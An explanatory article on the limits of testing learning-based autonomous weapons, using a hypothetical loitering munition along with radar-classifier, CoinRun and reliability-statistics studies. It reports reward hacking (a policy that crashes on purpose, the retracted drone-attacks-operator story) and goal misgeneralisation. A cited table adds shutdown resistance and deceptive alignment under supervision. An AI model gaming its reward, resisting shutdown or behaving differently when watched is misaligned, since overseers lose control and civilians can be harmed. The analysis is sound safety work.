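# The limits of testing as a safeguard for autonomous weapons that learn

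## What is an autonomous weapon that learns, and what does it mean to test one?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Some contain a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Armed forces test weapons before issuing them to troops. With hand-written rules, an engineer can also read the program and work out what it will do in a given case. A neural network consists of numbers, often millions of them, that mean little to a reader, so the people who approve a learning-based weapon depend much more on watching it perform.

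### Definition

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. A common starting point is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which applies the term to any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage [attack] targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the revision dropped "human" but defined an operator as a person, so the scope of the term did not change.

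The Department of Defense distinguishes autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator therefore selects a target by locking a missile onto one tank, but not by sending out a munition to find tanks. Image classifiers recognise types of object, so on this reading a weapon that attacks whatever its classifier recognises is autonomous. It is still autonomous if an operator can watch it and call off the attack, as long as it doesn't need permission to attack.

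The wording may change soon, because in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande's *Defining Autonomy* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) argues that the new text should also cover the command software that assigns targets to drones, since that software may soon select them. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) favours a more modest update, though it also finds that no one can agree on what the term means. This disagreement matters less for testing than for a treaty, because a classifier on board a drone and a program that directs a hundred drones can both be learned components, and they are difficult to test in much the same way.

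### Autonomy without learning, and learning without autonomy

The American definition of an autonomous weapon does not require artificial intelligence. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, quoted a Pentagon official who expected that some autonomous weapons would continue to operate without it. Older munitions already did. The think tank CNAS (2021) reported that the US military eventually fielded weapons that automated every step of an attack, from detecting and identifying a target to homing in on it. A munition that dives on any radar transmitting on a listed frequency is autonomous under the directive, though it uses no machine learning.

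The reverse case is common in Ukraine. According to CSIS, drones there routinely use automatic target recognition, while a commander typically still decides whether to attack. It is less clear whether anyone has gone further. Bondar and Mande write in one place that no one has fielded a drone with complete autonomy on board, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported the Pentagon's position in June 2026 that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The article also described revised American targeting doctrine, which is not public, under which the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". Weapons that are both autonomous and learned are thus at an early stage of use at most, and armed forces are preparing for more of them.

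### An example

A hypothetical loitering munition will serve as an example. It is a small winged drone that carries a warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. An operator draws the search area on a map, sets a time limit and launches the drone. Nobody intervenes after launch.

The munition has two learned components. An image classifier takes each frame from the camera and returns a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of an armoured vehicle. When the score passes 0.9, a few lines of ordinary code start an attack. A flight policy takes the munition's position, its speed, the wind and the location of the detected vehicle, and returns commands for the motor and control surfaces. The rest of the software, including the time limit and the map boundary, is conventional. The makers intend the munition for use in daylight, over open farmland and in moderate wind.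 These conditions are part of its operating envelope, which is the stated set of conditions, including the kinds of target and opponent, in which a system has approval for use.

### How the two components learn

The classifier comes from supervised learning, which means learning from examples with the right answers attached. The developers collect, say, 100,000 aerial photographs, and people label each one "armoured vehicle" or "no armoured vehicle". The network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and so with useless answers. A training program feeds it a batch of photographs, measures how far its scores lie from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that make the average error small:

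(1/n) × [ℓ(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its label, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's score, and ℓ is a formula that turns the gap between score and label into a penalty. No one specifies what a tank looks like. The network can use any feature that lowers the penalty, such as tracks, a turret, a shadow or the mud around the vehicle.

The flight policy is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error rather than by copying right answers. The policy flies a simulated munition, and a formula written by the developers awards points, for instance 100 for reaching the target and minus 1 for each second of flight. The training program adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high totals become more likely. After millions of simulated flights, the policy may earn a high total reward, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T over a flight of T steps. Whether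 a high total means good flying depends on the formula and the simulator.

A network with enough weights can memorise its examples, so developers never judge it on the photographs it trained on. Before training, they divide the collection, typically into 80,000 photographs for training, 10,000 for choosing between versions of the network, and 10,000, called the test set, that nobody uses until the end. (Machine-learning engineers call the middle group the "validation set", which has little to do with validation in the military sense explained below.) A good score on the test set is evidence that the network has learned something that carries over to new photographs. But developers usually divide the collection at random, so the new photographs come from the same cameras, seasons and places as the old ones. If every tank in the collection stood on a muddy training ground, every tank in the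 test set did too. Tests of the flight policy have a similar limitation, because developers can try it on simulated flights it has never made, but the simulated air stays the same.

### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

Military documents usually group the terms "test", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation". The glossary of Directive 3000.09 spells out the abbreviations "T&E" and "V&V" but does not define the terms, so their meanings come from general engineering usage.

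Testing is running a system under stated conditions and recording what happens. Evaluation is judging the results against stated criteria, and it can go wrong even when the testing was sound, because the same results can be excellent for one use and poor for another. Suppose tests show that the classifier detects 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. Those rates look excellent on a range full of tanks. But in a district with 3 armoured vehicles and 300 civilian ones, the classifier will on average flag about 3 armoured vehicles (95 per cent of 3) and 3 civilian ones (1 per cent of 300). If the munition attacks the first vehicle that its classifier flags, it is about as likely to hit a civilian vehicle as an armoured one.

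Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. If the specification requires 95 per cent detection in daylight, the tests above verify the system. Validation is checking that the system, and the specification itself, serve the intended use. Some armies carry their wounded in armoured ambulances, which the law of war protects from attack. A classifier that flags an armoured ambulance meets its specification, but the munition's attack on it would be a grave wrong. Verification would not reveal this mistake, because the specification itself treats "armoured vehicle" as if it meant "lawful target".

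Armed forces also divide testing by its purpose. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still working on a system and checks whether it meets its specification. For the munition, that would include scoring the classifier on the test set, running the flight policy in the simulator and making instrumented flights over a range. Operational testing comes later and checks whether the system works for its users in realistic conditions. Ordinary soldiers would launch production models in poor weather, against people who hide their vehicles and put out decoys. The Department of Defense requires both kinds of testing for autonomous weapons.

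A weapon can fail even if each of its components does well in developmental testing. For example, the flight policy determines the height and angle from which the camera views a vehicle. If the policy learned to approach low and from behind, but most photographs in the classifier's collection were taken from high overhead, the two components can pass their own tests and still fail together. Only a test of the whole munition would reveal this problem.

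A good test result can show that a weapon is reliable without showing that it is robust. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance across varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. Flights over sunlit farmland can show that the munition is reliable there, but not what it would do over a snow-covered suburb, where it may well be used if a war moves or a commander is desperate.

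### Random failures and systematic faults

Traditional weapons testing is good at finding hardware that breaks. Suppose that in one munition out of 200, the motor that moves the rudder seizes in flight. This is a random failure. Nobody can predict which unit will fail or when, but the rate across many units is steady, and an army can estimate it by launching a few hundred munitions and counting the failures. Engineers can also reduce the rate by fitting a spare motor. If two motors each fail in 1 flight out of 200, independently of each other, both fail in only 1 flight out of 40,000.

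A systematic fault comes from the design and is present in every copy. Suppose that the classifier mistakes a tractor with a raised front loader for an armoured vehicle whenever the sun is low. All the munitions carry the same weights, so they will all make this error. An army that launches a thousand of them over farmland at dusk may get a thousand wrong decisions in one evening, rather than one in 200. A second copy of the classifier can't catch the error, because it will return the same score for the same image.

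Testing also reveals the two in different ways. Launching 500 munitions at noon gives a good estimate of how often rudder motors seize, but no information about the tractor fault, which appears at dusk. To find that fault, a tester has to vary the conditions and happen upon the right combination, because testing more copies of the weapon under the same conditions does not help.

Ordinary software also has systematic faults, but a programmer who finds one can usually trace it to a line of code and correct it. A built-in fault is a systematic fault that the data, the objective or the training process has embedded in a learned component. It cannot be traced to a line of code because it is spread across the network's weights, and the code that runs the network may be flawless. Such a fault also does not fit easily into the official definition of failure. The Department of Defense defines a failure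 as, among other things, an inability to perform "as intended or designed", and lists likely causes such as coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The list is expressly incomplete, but it does not mention training data or training objectives. The classifier that attacks the tractor is applying what it learned, so it is not malfunctioning in any mechanical sense.

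### Frozen components and in-service learning

All this assumes that the weights don't change. A component is frozen if its developers stop training it before the weapon reaches troops. The network in the field then has exactly the same weights as the one on the test range, so the test results at least apply to the right network. Developers can still improve a frozen component by retraining it at a depot and issuing a new version, but each version is a new network, and correcting the tractor error may break something that used to work. The Department of Defense therefore requires further testing of changes made after the first round of operational tests.

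In-service learning is learning that continues after the weapon has been fielded. The munition's classifier might adjust its weights after every mission, using the images it has just gathered. This is attractive in a war where the enemy repaints and re-covers its vehicles every few weeks, but it is close to the worst case for a tester. The test results apply to a network that no longer exists, and munitions with different histories gradually become different weapons. A fault may then appear in one unit, as a random failure does, yet recur whenever the same conditions return, as a systematic fault does. An opponent could even influence the training by choosing what the cameras record.

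Testing therefore has its best chance of working on a frozen component. But testing comes after training, when any fault that training caused is already in the weights and in every copy. The test set and the simulator may also have the same gaps as the data that caused the fault. A test can expose the fault if it includes the conditions that trigger it, but it cannot remove the fault.

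## How do faults enter a weapon while it is learning?

The score that guides training, whether it comes from labelled examples or a reward formula, is only a proxy for what the developers want. A built-in fault arises when unwanted behaviour scores at least as well as the wanted behaviour. Built-in faults arise mainly through shortcuts and gaps in the data, reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and underspecification. An enemy can also plant a fault deliberately. Most of the classic experiments are several years old and used small networks or simple games, but work from 2025 and 2026 has reproduced the shortcut problem in newer networks and explained more about when the other faults occur.

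### Shortcuts and gaps in the data

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. If every tank in the training data stands on mud, relying on the mud lowers the training penalty as much as relying on the turret does, so training does not favour the turret.

The best-documented military example comes from radar. MSTAR is a public set of radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. Networks now identify the vehicle in about 99 per cent of its test images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.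 Shaya repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types whose makers contrast its five scenes with MSTAR's single grass field. There the network was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its MSTAR result reproduces an effect that radar researchers first reported in 2004.

These figures show that the ground can reveal which vehicle is in an image, but not that a network would use the ground when the vehicle is also visible. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, tested this on eight networks. They divided each MSTAR image into vehicle, shadow and background, and ran the networks on every combination of the three regions, replacing missing regions with faint noise. They then calculated each region's Shapley value,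 a measure of credit from game theory, by taking a weighted average of how much restoring the region changed the score for the right answer. The background's share of the credit ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. The network with the best test accuracy, 98.2 per cent, also relied on the background most, with 50 per cent of the credit going to the background and 27 per cent to the vehicle.

Gaps in the training data cause another kind of error. A vehicle looks different to a radar that views it from a steeper angle, and Shaya measured the effect by training networks on images from some angles and testing them on images from others. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. In another experiment, 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle, while ten others had images only from 45 degrees away. The networks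 identified those ten correctly in 9 per cent of cases, down from 22.4 per cent when no type had training images at the test angle. They mistook 89.5 per cent of the images of the ten for one of the other 30 types, apparently because they had learned that an image from that angle always shows one of the 30.

The same thing could happen to the munition. Suppose its developers photographed armoured vehicles from low down on an army range, but civilian vehicles mostly from high overhead. The classifier would then learn to treat a low viewpoint as evidence of armour. If the flight policy made the munition approach its targets from low down, the classifier would tend to classify tractors as tanks. The size of the effect in camera images is unknown, since Shaya's figures are for radar.

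Labels can introduce faults too. Random labelling errors mostly cancel out over 100,000 photographs, but the network learns a consistent mistake. If the people labelling the photographs label every tractor with a raised front loader as an armoured vehicle, the training penalty will push the classifier to do the same.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is scoring well on the training objective by behaviour that the designers did not want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises the usual formal account, which separates the proxy reward r̂, the formula that the developers wrote, from the true reward r\*, which expresses what they wanted. On a definition that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022, the proxy is hackable if there are two policies A and B for which

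r̂(A) > r̂(B) but r\*(A) < r\*(B)

Training on the proxy then favours A, although A is really the worse policy.

The munition's reward formula gives 100 points for reaching the target and deducts 1 point for each second of flight. If the detected vehicle is 150 seconds away, flying to it earns 100 − 150 = −50 points, while diving into the ground after 5 seconds ends the flight and earns −5. A policy that maximises this reward therefore crashes whenever the target is more than 105 seconds away, and flies normally when it is closer. Developers who test it only on nearby targets will miss this fault.

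A penalty for crashing would correct this mistake, but someone has to think of adding it. Trial and error is attractive because it finds methods that nobody thought of, as it has in simulated dogfights, and it finds loopholes in a reward formula in the same way. Developers also have an incentive to leave loopholes open. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) point out in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that a system prevented from hacking its reward will always obtain a lower reward. The corrected policy therefore looks worse by the developers' own measure.

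More recent experiments have made it possible to watch the process. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small language model with rewards from a second model that acted as judge. The researchers had given the judge known biases, so they could see when the first model began to exploit them. Training found a bias sooner when it was closely entangled with genuinely good answers. A flaw that mostly accompanies good performance is also hard for testers to spot from outside. The researchers located the start of the exploitation in the training logs, which a team that tests only the finished weapon might never see. But the experiment used a language model writing answers, so the result is weak evidence of how often a flight policy would do the same.

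The most famous story of a weapon hacking its reward is false. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, recounts how the Guardian reported in June 2023 that a simulated US Air Force drone had "killed" its operator. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, chief of AI test and operations, had described a drone that earned points for destroying air defences but whose operator could veto its attacks. In his account, the drone attacked the operator and then, after being told not to, the control tower. A retraction followed within a day. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton explained that he had been describing a thought experiment.

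The story is therefore not evidence that drones behave this way, though the mechanism it describes is sound. A formula that rewards kills and has no penalty for the operator's death would score such a policy above an obedient one. Wood argues that a weapon that did this in testing would fail its review, and that testing is meant to find such behaviour. He is right about a fault this obvious, provided the simulation includes an operator and a tower that the drone can attack, but testers could more easily miss a policy that gives up on distant targets.

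### Goal misgeneralisation

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward formula. A goal here means the outcome that a system's actions reliably bring about, and does not imply any wish or understanding. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new conditions.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. The best-known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved it to random places. The trained agent (the program that controls the character) still dodged the enemies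 skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

A success rate alone can hide this kind of fault. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the relocated coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent, and the difference may reflect only the first agent's greater skill at staying alive. It played well but headed for the wrong place. A tester who saw only the 59 per cent figure might conclude that the agent was clumsy.

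The goal a system has learned is difficult to identify, even for people looking for it. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far. Yet the part of the same system that estimates future reward during training gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. That part had learned to associate the wall with reward, while the part that chose the agent's actions simply moved right.

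Suppose the detected vehicle is always near the centre of the search area in the munition's simulator. Flying to the vehicle and flying to the centre then earn the same reward, so the flight policy may learn to fly to the centre. If the classifier later detects a tank near the edge, the munition may still dive accurately on the centre and hit a farmhouse there.

Langosco and colleagues note that a system that hacks its reward still scores highly on the reward formula, whereas one that misgeneralises its goal scores poorly once conditions change. A tester with the developers' formula can therefore move the vehicle and detect the munition that flies to the centre by its low score. But the tester can never use that formula to detect the munition that crashes on purpose, however varied the tests.

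A small change to the training can fix the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced it. Shah and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that scattering the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But both teams knew which two goals they were trying to separate, which developers of a weapon have to guess.

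Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a result about how rare the separating situations can be before training fails. Let α be the share of training situations in which the wrong goal can cost reward under the right one, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training never finds a perfect policy, so let it stop anywhere within ε of the best possible average. If

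α ≤ ε

then some policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere counts as fully trained. If the simulator places the vehicle away from the centre in 1 flight out of 200, α is 0.005. Developers who accept any policy within 0.01 of the best average could end up with one that always flies to the centre. The theorem shows only that this can happen, not how likely it is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied a remedy that replaces the fixed mixture of training situations with an automatic adversary, which searches for situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable result. For the munition, it would keep moving the vehicle away from the centre until the policy learned to follow it. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation within the range of situations it can generate. In their experiments, existing versions did better than ordinary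 training but still sometimes failed. The method also needs a simulator that can produce the unusual situations, since a munition cannot learn to avoid farmhouses in a simulator without them, and a reward that is correct in those situations.

It is hard to predict which wrong goal a system will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a larger study in similar mazes, in which shape usually mattered more than colour. Its simple mathematical model predicted the agents' preferences well from their training history, which is encouraging, but the study used only a few coloured shapes in small mazes.

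### Underspecification

Underspecification occurs when many different models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and D the number of days they stay infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.45 and D = 4, so both fit the early counts equally well. But under the standard equations, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 12 per cent at the peak of the second.

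A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, so there is far more room for this. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. On ordinary test photographs their accuracy was nearly identical, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. The researchers then ran stress tests, using deliberately altered or unusual inputs. On heavily pixelated photographs the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as much. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score under stress.

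D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that diagnose eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten networks that differed only in their random starting point varied more in performance on a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test set. This problem, called underspecification, can occur when a sound network would score just as well as a faulty one, because nothing in training then favours the sound one. With a shortcut, the faulty network scores better. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgement, so a network had to use it to get the best possible score.

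Shaya's radar study is a recent military example. Networks trained on the vehicle alone scored 98.5 per cent on MSTAR, so a network could do very well without using the background. Shaya also compared two modern networks, one first trained on ordinary photographs and the other on about 180,000 radar images. Both scored 99.1 per cent on complete images. When the vehicle was removed, the first scored 73.3 per cent and the radar-trained one 79.2. Someone comparing only their standard scores would not have known that they differed in how much they could extract from the background.

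Suppose the munition's developers train ten classifiers, and each detects about 95 per cent of the armoured vehicles in the test set. One depends mainly on turrets, another on tracks and a third on mud. The developers issue the one that scores 95.1 per cent, which is the best by a tenth of a point. Their choice is more or less random with respect to how the classifier will behave on snow.

A weapon that keeps learning after it reaches troops can develop the same problem. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how engineers in the 1970s and 1980s encountered it in adaptive controllers, which adjusted their own settings as they ran. Such a controller could work well for a long time and then suddenly oscillate. While conditions were steady, its input contained too little information to determine the settings, so they drifted. The failure occurred only when the controller was running the real machinery,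 and the designers could not predict it. A classifier that updates itself over weeks of uneventful patrols could drift in a similar way.

### How tests inherit the fault

Testers would catch many of these faults if their tests were independent of the training, but often the tests are not. A test set split off from the training collection contains the same shortcuts, and Shaya measured how much this can hide. Networks trained on two simple scenes from ATRNet-STAR scored 96.8 per cent on images from those scenes that had been kept out of training, but 22.8 per cent on three new, more cluttered scenes. Networks that saw only the vehicle scored 30.8 per cent on the new scenes, so the background there was misleading the other networks. It was not the whole problem, since even the vehicle-only networks were wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Testing on ten times as many images from the original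 two scenes would have made the 96.8 per cent estimate more precise without revealing the poor performance on new scenes.

Repeated testing can introduce faults. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon whose training covers many climates but whose field trials all take place in temperate Europe. Each time the developers adjust the weapon to do better in trials, the trials in effect become part of its training and fit it more closely to Europe. It may then do badly in the tropics even though its training data included them.

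A tester who applies the developers' mistaken requirement will reproduce their mistake. Suppose that 200 of the munition's 10,000 test photographs show tractors with raised loaders, and that the labelling team has marked them all as armoured vehicles. The developers will choose a classifier that has learned the team's mistake and scores 100 per cent over one that identifies every photograph correctly and scores 98 per cent. An honest tester with no connection to the project could use the same labels and get the same result. The labels and the requirement, as well as the tester, therefore have to be independent of the developers.

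Finally, a test set may contain too few of the photographs that would distinguish a sound classifier from a faulty one. Suppose that 5 of the 10,000 show an armoured vehicle on clean ground. Relying on mud can make a classifier get at most those 5 wrong, which would lower its score by 0.05 percentage points. Chance variation in which photographs are in the test set moves a score of 95 per cent by about 0.2 points, which is enough to hide the difference. This is Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem in another setting. A rare situation has little effect on an average, whether the average is used to train the classifier or to test it.

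### Colijn and Podar's critique of testing

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) applies several of these ideas to weapons. The white paper responds to a draft text from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that the text puts too much confidence in testing and oversight. It contains no original experiments. Its central table lists nine assumptions and the reasons each fails. The version below is condensed and adds a column on the support the paper cites.

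| Risk | Assumption | Why it fails, according to Colijn and Podar | Support cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box decisions | Testing ensures predictability | Nobody understands or controls the inner workings | None specific |
| Immeasurability | Comprehensive testing captures all risks | Nobody can fully anticipate or measure emergent behaviour | A book arguing that AI is uncontrollable |
| Degradation | Rigorous testing must come before deployment | Accuracy falls over time | A survey of methods for detecting the decline |
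| Human values | Programmed goals reflect ethical principles | AI lacks moral judgement | A paper on aligning AI with shared human values |
| Reward hacking | Metrics capture true goals | Systems game the metrics | A research agenda and an OpenAI article on measurement |
| Goal misgeneralisation | AI clearly understands its goals | AI misapplies goals in complex settings | Experiments, including CoinRun |
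| Stop button | Operators can always intervene | AI resists shutdown | A theoretical paper from 2015 |
| Specification gaming | Rules and constraints prevent misuse | AI exploits loopholes | An introductory policy brief |
| Deceptive alignment | Testing ensures that AI follows human objectives | AI only appears aligned under supervision | A theoretical paper from 2019 |

Some rows of the table are better supported than others. Repeated experiments support goal misgeneralisation, though they used agents in games. Reward hacking is clearly defined and has also been shown in experiments. Specification gaming is nearly the same thing, so the table contains fewer than nine separate reasons. The row on degradation is also well founded, since a classifier cannot recognise a uniform or a vehicle that changed after its training, but this is a reason to test again later rather than an argument against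 testing.

The rows on shutdown and deception are much weaker as claims about weapons. Colijn and Podar's example for the stop button is a unit with orders to "defend at all costs" that ignores a recall. For deceptive alignment, they imagine a surveillance system that raises false alarms in the field to avoid being shut down for poor performance. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the sources cited for them are theoretical. Researchers take both possibilities seriously in advanced language models, which can process information about their operators and their own situation. The munition's classifier receives a photograph and returns a number. It has no input that could register a recall, so if the munition ignores one, a jammed radio is the more likely reason.

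Several of Colijn and Podar's arguments also assume a system that keeps adapting after deployment, which a frozen component does not do. Their nine-row table omits the fault with the best military evidence, the shortcuts that go unnoticed when developers split one set of data at random for training and testing, even though their introduction describes this practice. Their conclusion that nobody can reliably control autonomous weapons is much broader than the experiments support. The experiments do show that a good score on data from the same source as the training data is poor evidence that a system has no built-in fault.

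### Are these just ordinary design faults?

An engineer might object that none of this is new, since all software faults are design faults and armed forces have dealt with them for decades. Wood gives the example of six American F-22 fighters that were flying across the Pacific in February 2007. When they reached the international date line, their computers crashed, and they lost navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications. Testers had missed the fault, just as they might miss one in a neural network.

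The objection is right about where such faults come from. Ordinary software can also meet a mistaken specification perfectly, and its testers can share the mistake. But it differs from a learned system in what happens after someone finds the fault. According to Wood, some part of the F-22's code apparently could not handle the jump in time at the date line, and the aircraft were quickly fixed. Once engineers have found the faulty lines, they can work out which conditions trigger them, search for the same error elsewhere and check that a correction doesn't affect the rest of the program.

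When the munition's classifier mistakes a tractor for a tank at dusk, the developers cannot trace the error to particular lines of code. They know of one photograph that produces it, but not whether the cause is the tractor's loader, the low sun, the long shadow or all of these together, so they cannot tell which other images would produce it. They can retrain the classifier on more photographs of tractors, but this may cause errors on images it used to classify correctly.

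Retraining also does not reliably remove what the network learned before. Brown and Young trained 96 agents in two stages, first to reach one kind of object and then another. Preferences for features from the first stage survived the second, even when those features played no part in the new task. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents also attached less value to the second object's new features. These were small agents in toy mazes, and nobody knows how strong the effect would be in a weapon. But the result suggests that a flight policy that learned to fly to the centre, and was then retrained on vehicles elsewhere, might still favour the centre in situations that the new training did not cover.

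## How much does a run of passed tests prove?

If the munition completes every test flight without a failure, testers can use a simple calculation to put an upper limit on its failure rate. The limit is valid only if the trials are independent of one another and resemble the situations in which soldiers will use the weapon. Both conditions are hard to meet with a learned component.

### The zero-failure bound

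Let p be the probability that the munition fails in a single trial. It then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A munition that fails in 1 trial out of 10 will pass ten in a row 35 per cent of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 10 per cent. Testers often ask for 95 per cent confidence, which means running enough trials that a munition with a failure rate of p would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

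n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. It takes 2,995 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the first of these numbers to about 4,740.

Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through 2,995 trials without failing only one time in 20. If a ministry tested 100 designs that all had this failure rate, about five would pass. People often misread the figure as a 95 per cent chance that the weapon is good enough.

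A frozen network always returns the same score for the same image, but it still has a probability of failure because the images it will receive are unpredictable. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the same explanation for ordinary software, where a program is either right or wrong on a given input but the outside world supplies the inputs unpredictably. The failure rate p is therefore the share of situations in which the munition fails, counting each situation as often as it occurs.

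Showing the classifier one photograph 2,995 times therefore amounts to a single trial. Video is only slightly better. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 2,995 frames in about 100 seconds, but they all show much the same scene.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a trial, such as one vehicle or one flight. Suppose the classifier mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for an armoured one, and the munition passes 50 civilian vehicles on a typical flight. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error during the flight is 1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰, or 4.9 per cent.

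### What a weapon programme can afford

The munition destroys itself when it attacks, so every full live trial uses one up. The table assumes a hypothetical price of $50,000 per munition and leaves out the cost of targets, crews and the range.

| Live trials, all successful | Failure rate ruled out with 95 per cent confidence | Cost of munitions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent or more | $0.5 million |
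| 30 | 9.5 per cent or more | $1.5 million |
| 100 | 3 per cent or more | $5 million |
| 299 | 1 per cent or more | $15 million |
| 2,995 | 0.1 per cent or more | $150 million |
| 29,956 | 0.01 per cent or more | $1.5 billion |

Butler and Finelli remarked that testers of expensive fault-tolerant systems, which have backups for their critical parts, can rarely afford more than ten copies. A munition that completed ten flawless flights could still fail one time in four.

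Testing with photographs and simulated flights is far cheaper than flying the whole munition. A computer can run the classifier on 29,956 photographs in minutes, but somebody has to determine the right answer for each one. Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking the answers often takes longer than running the program. These trials also test only part of the weapon, so they cannot replace flights of the whole munition.

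### Results from aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers have known about this problem since computers began to fly aircraft. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system that must fail no more than once in a billion 10-hour flights, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

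Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period without failures implies about the future. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no idea how reliable a program is, and it then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

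t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000. A clean record is therefore good evidence only about a period that is short compared with the record. An army that tests a munition for a few hundred hours and then flies thousands of them for a year is relying on many more hours of operation than it has tested.

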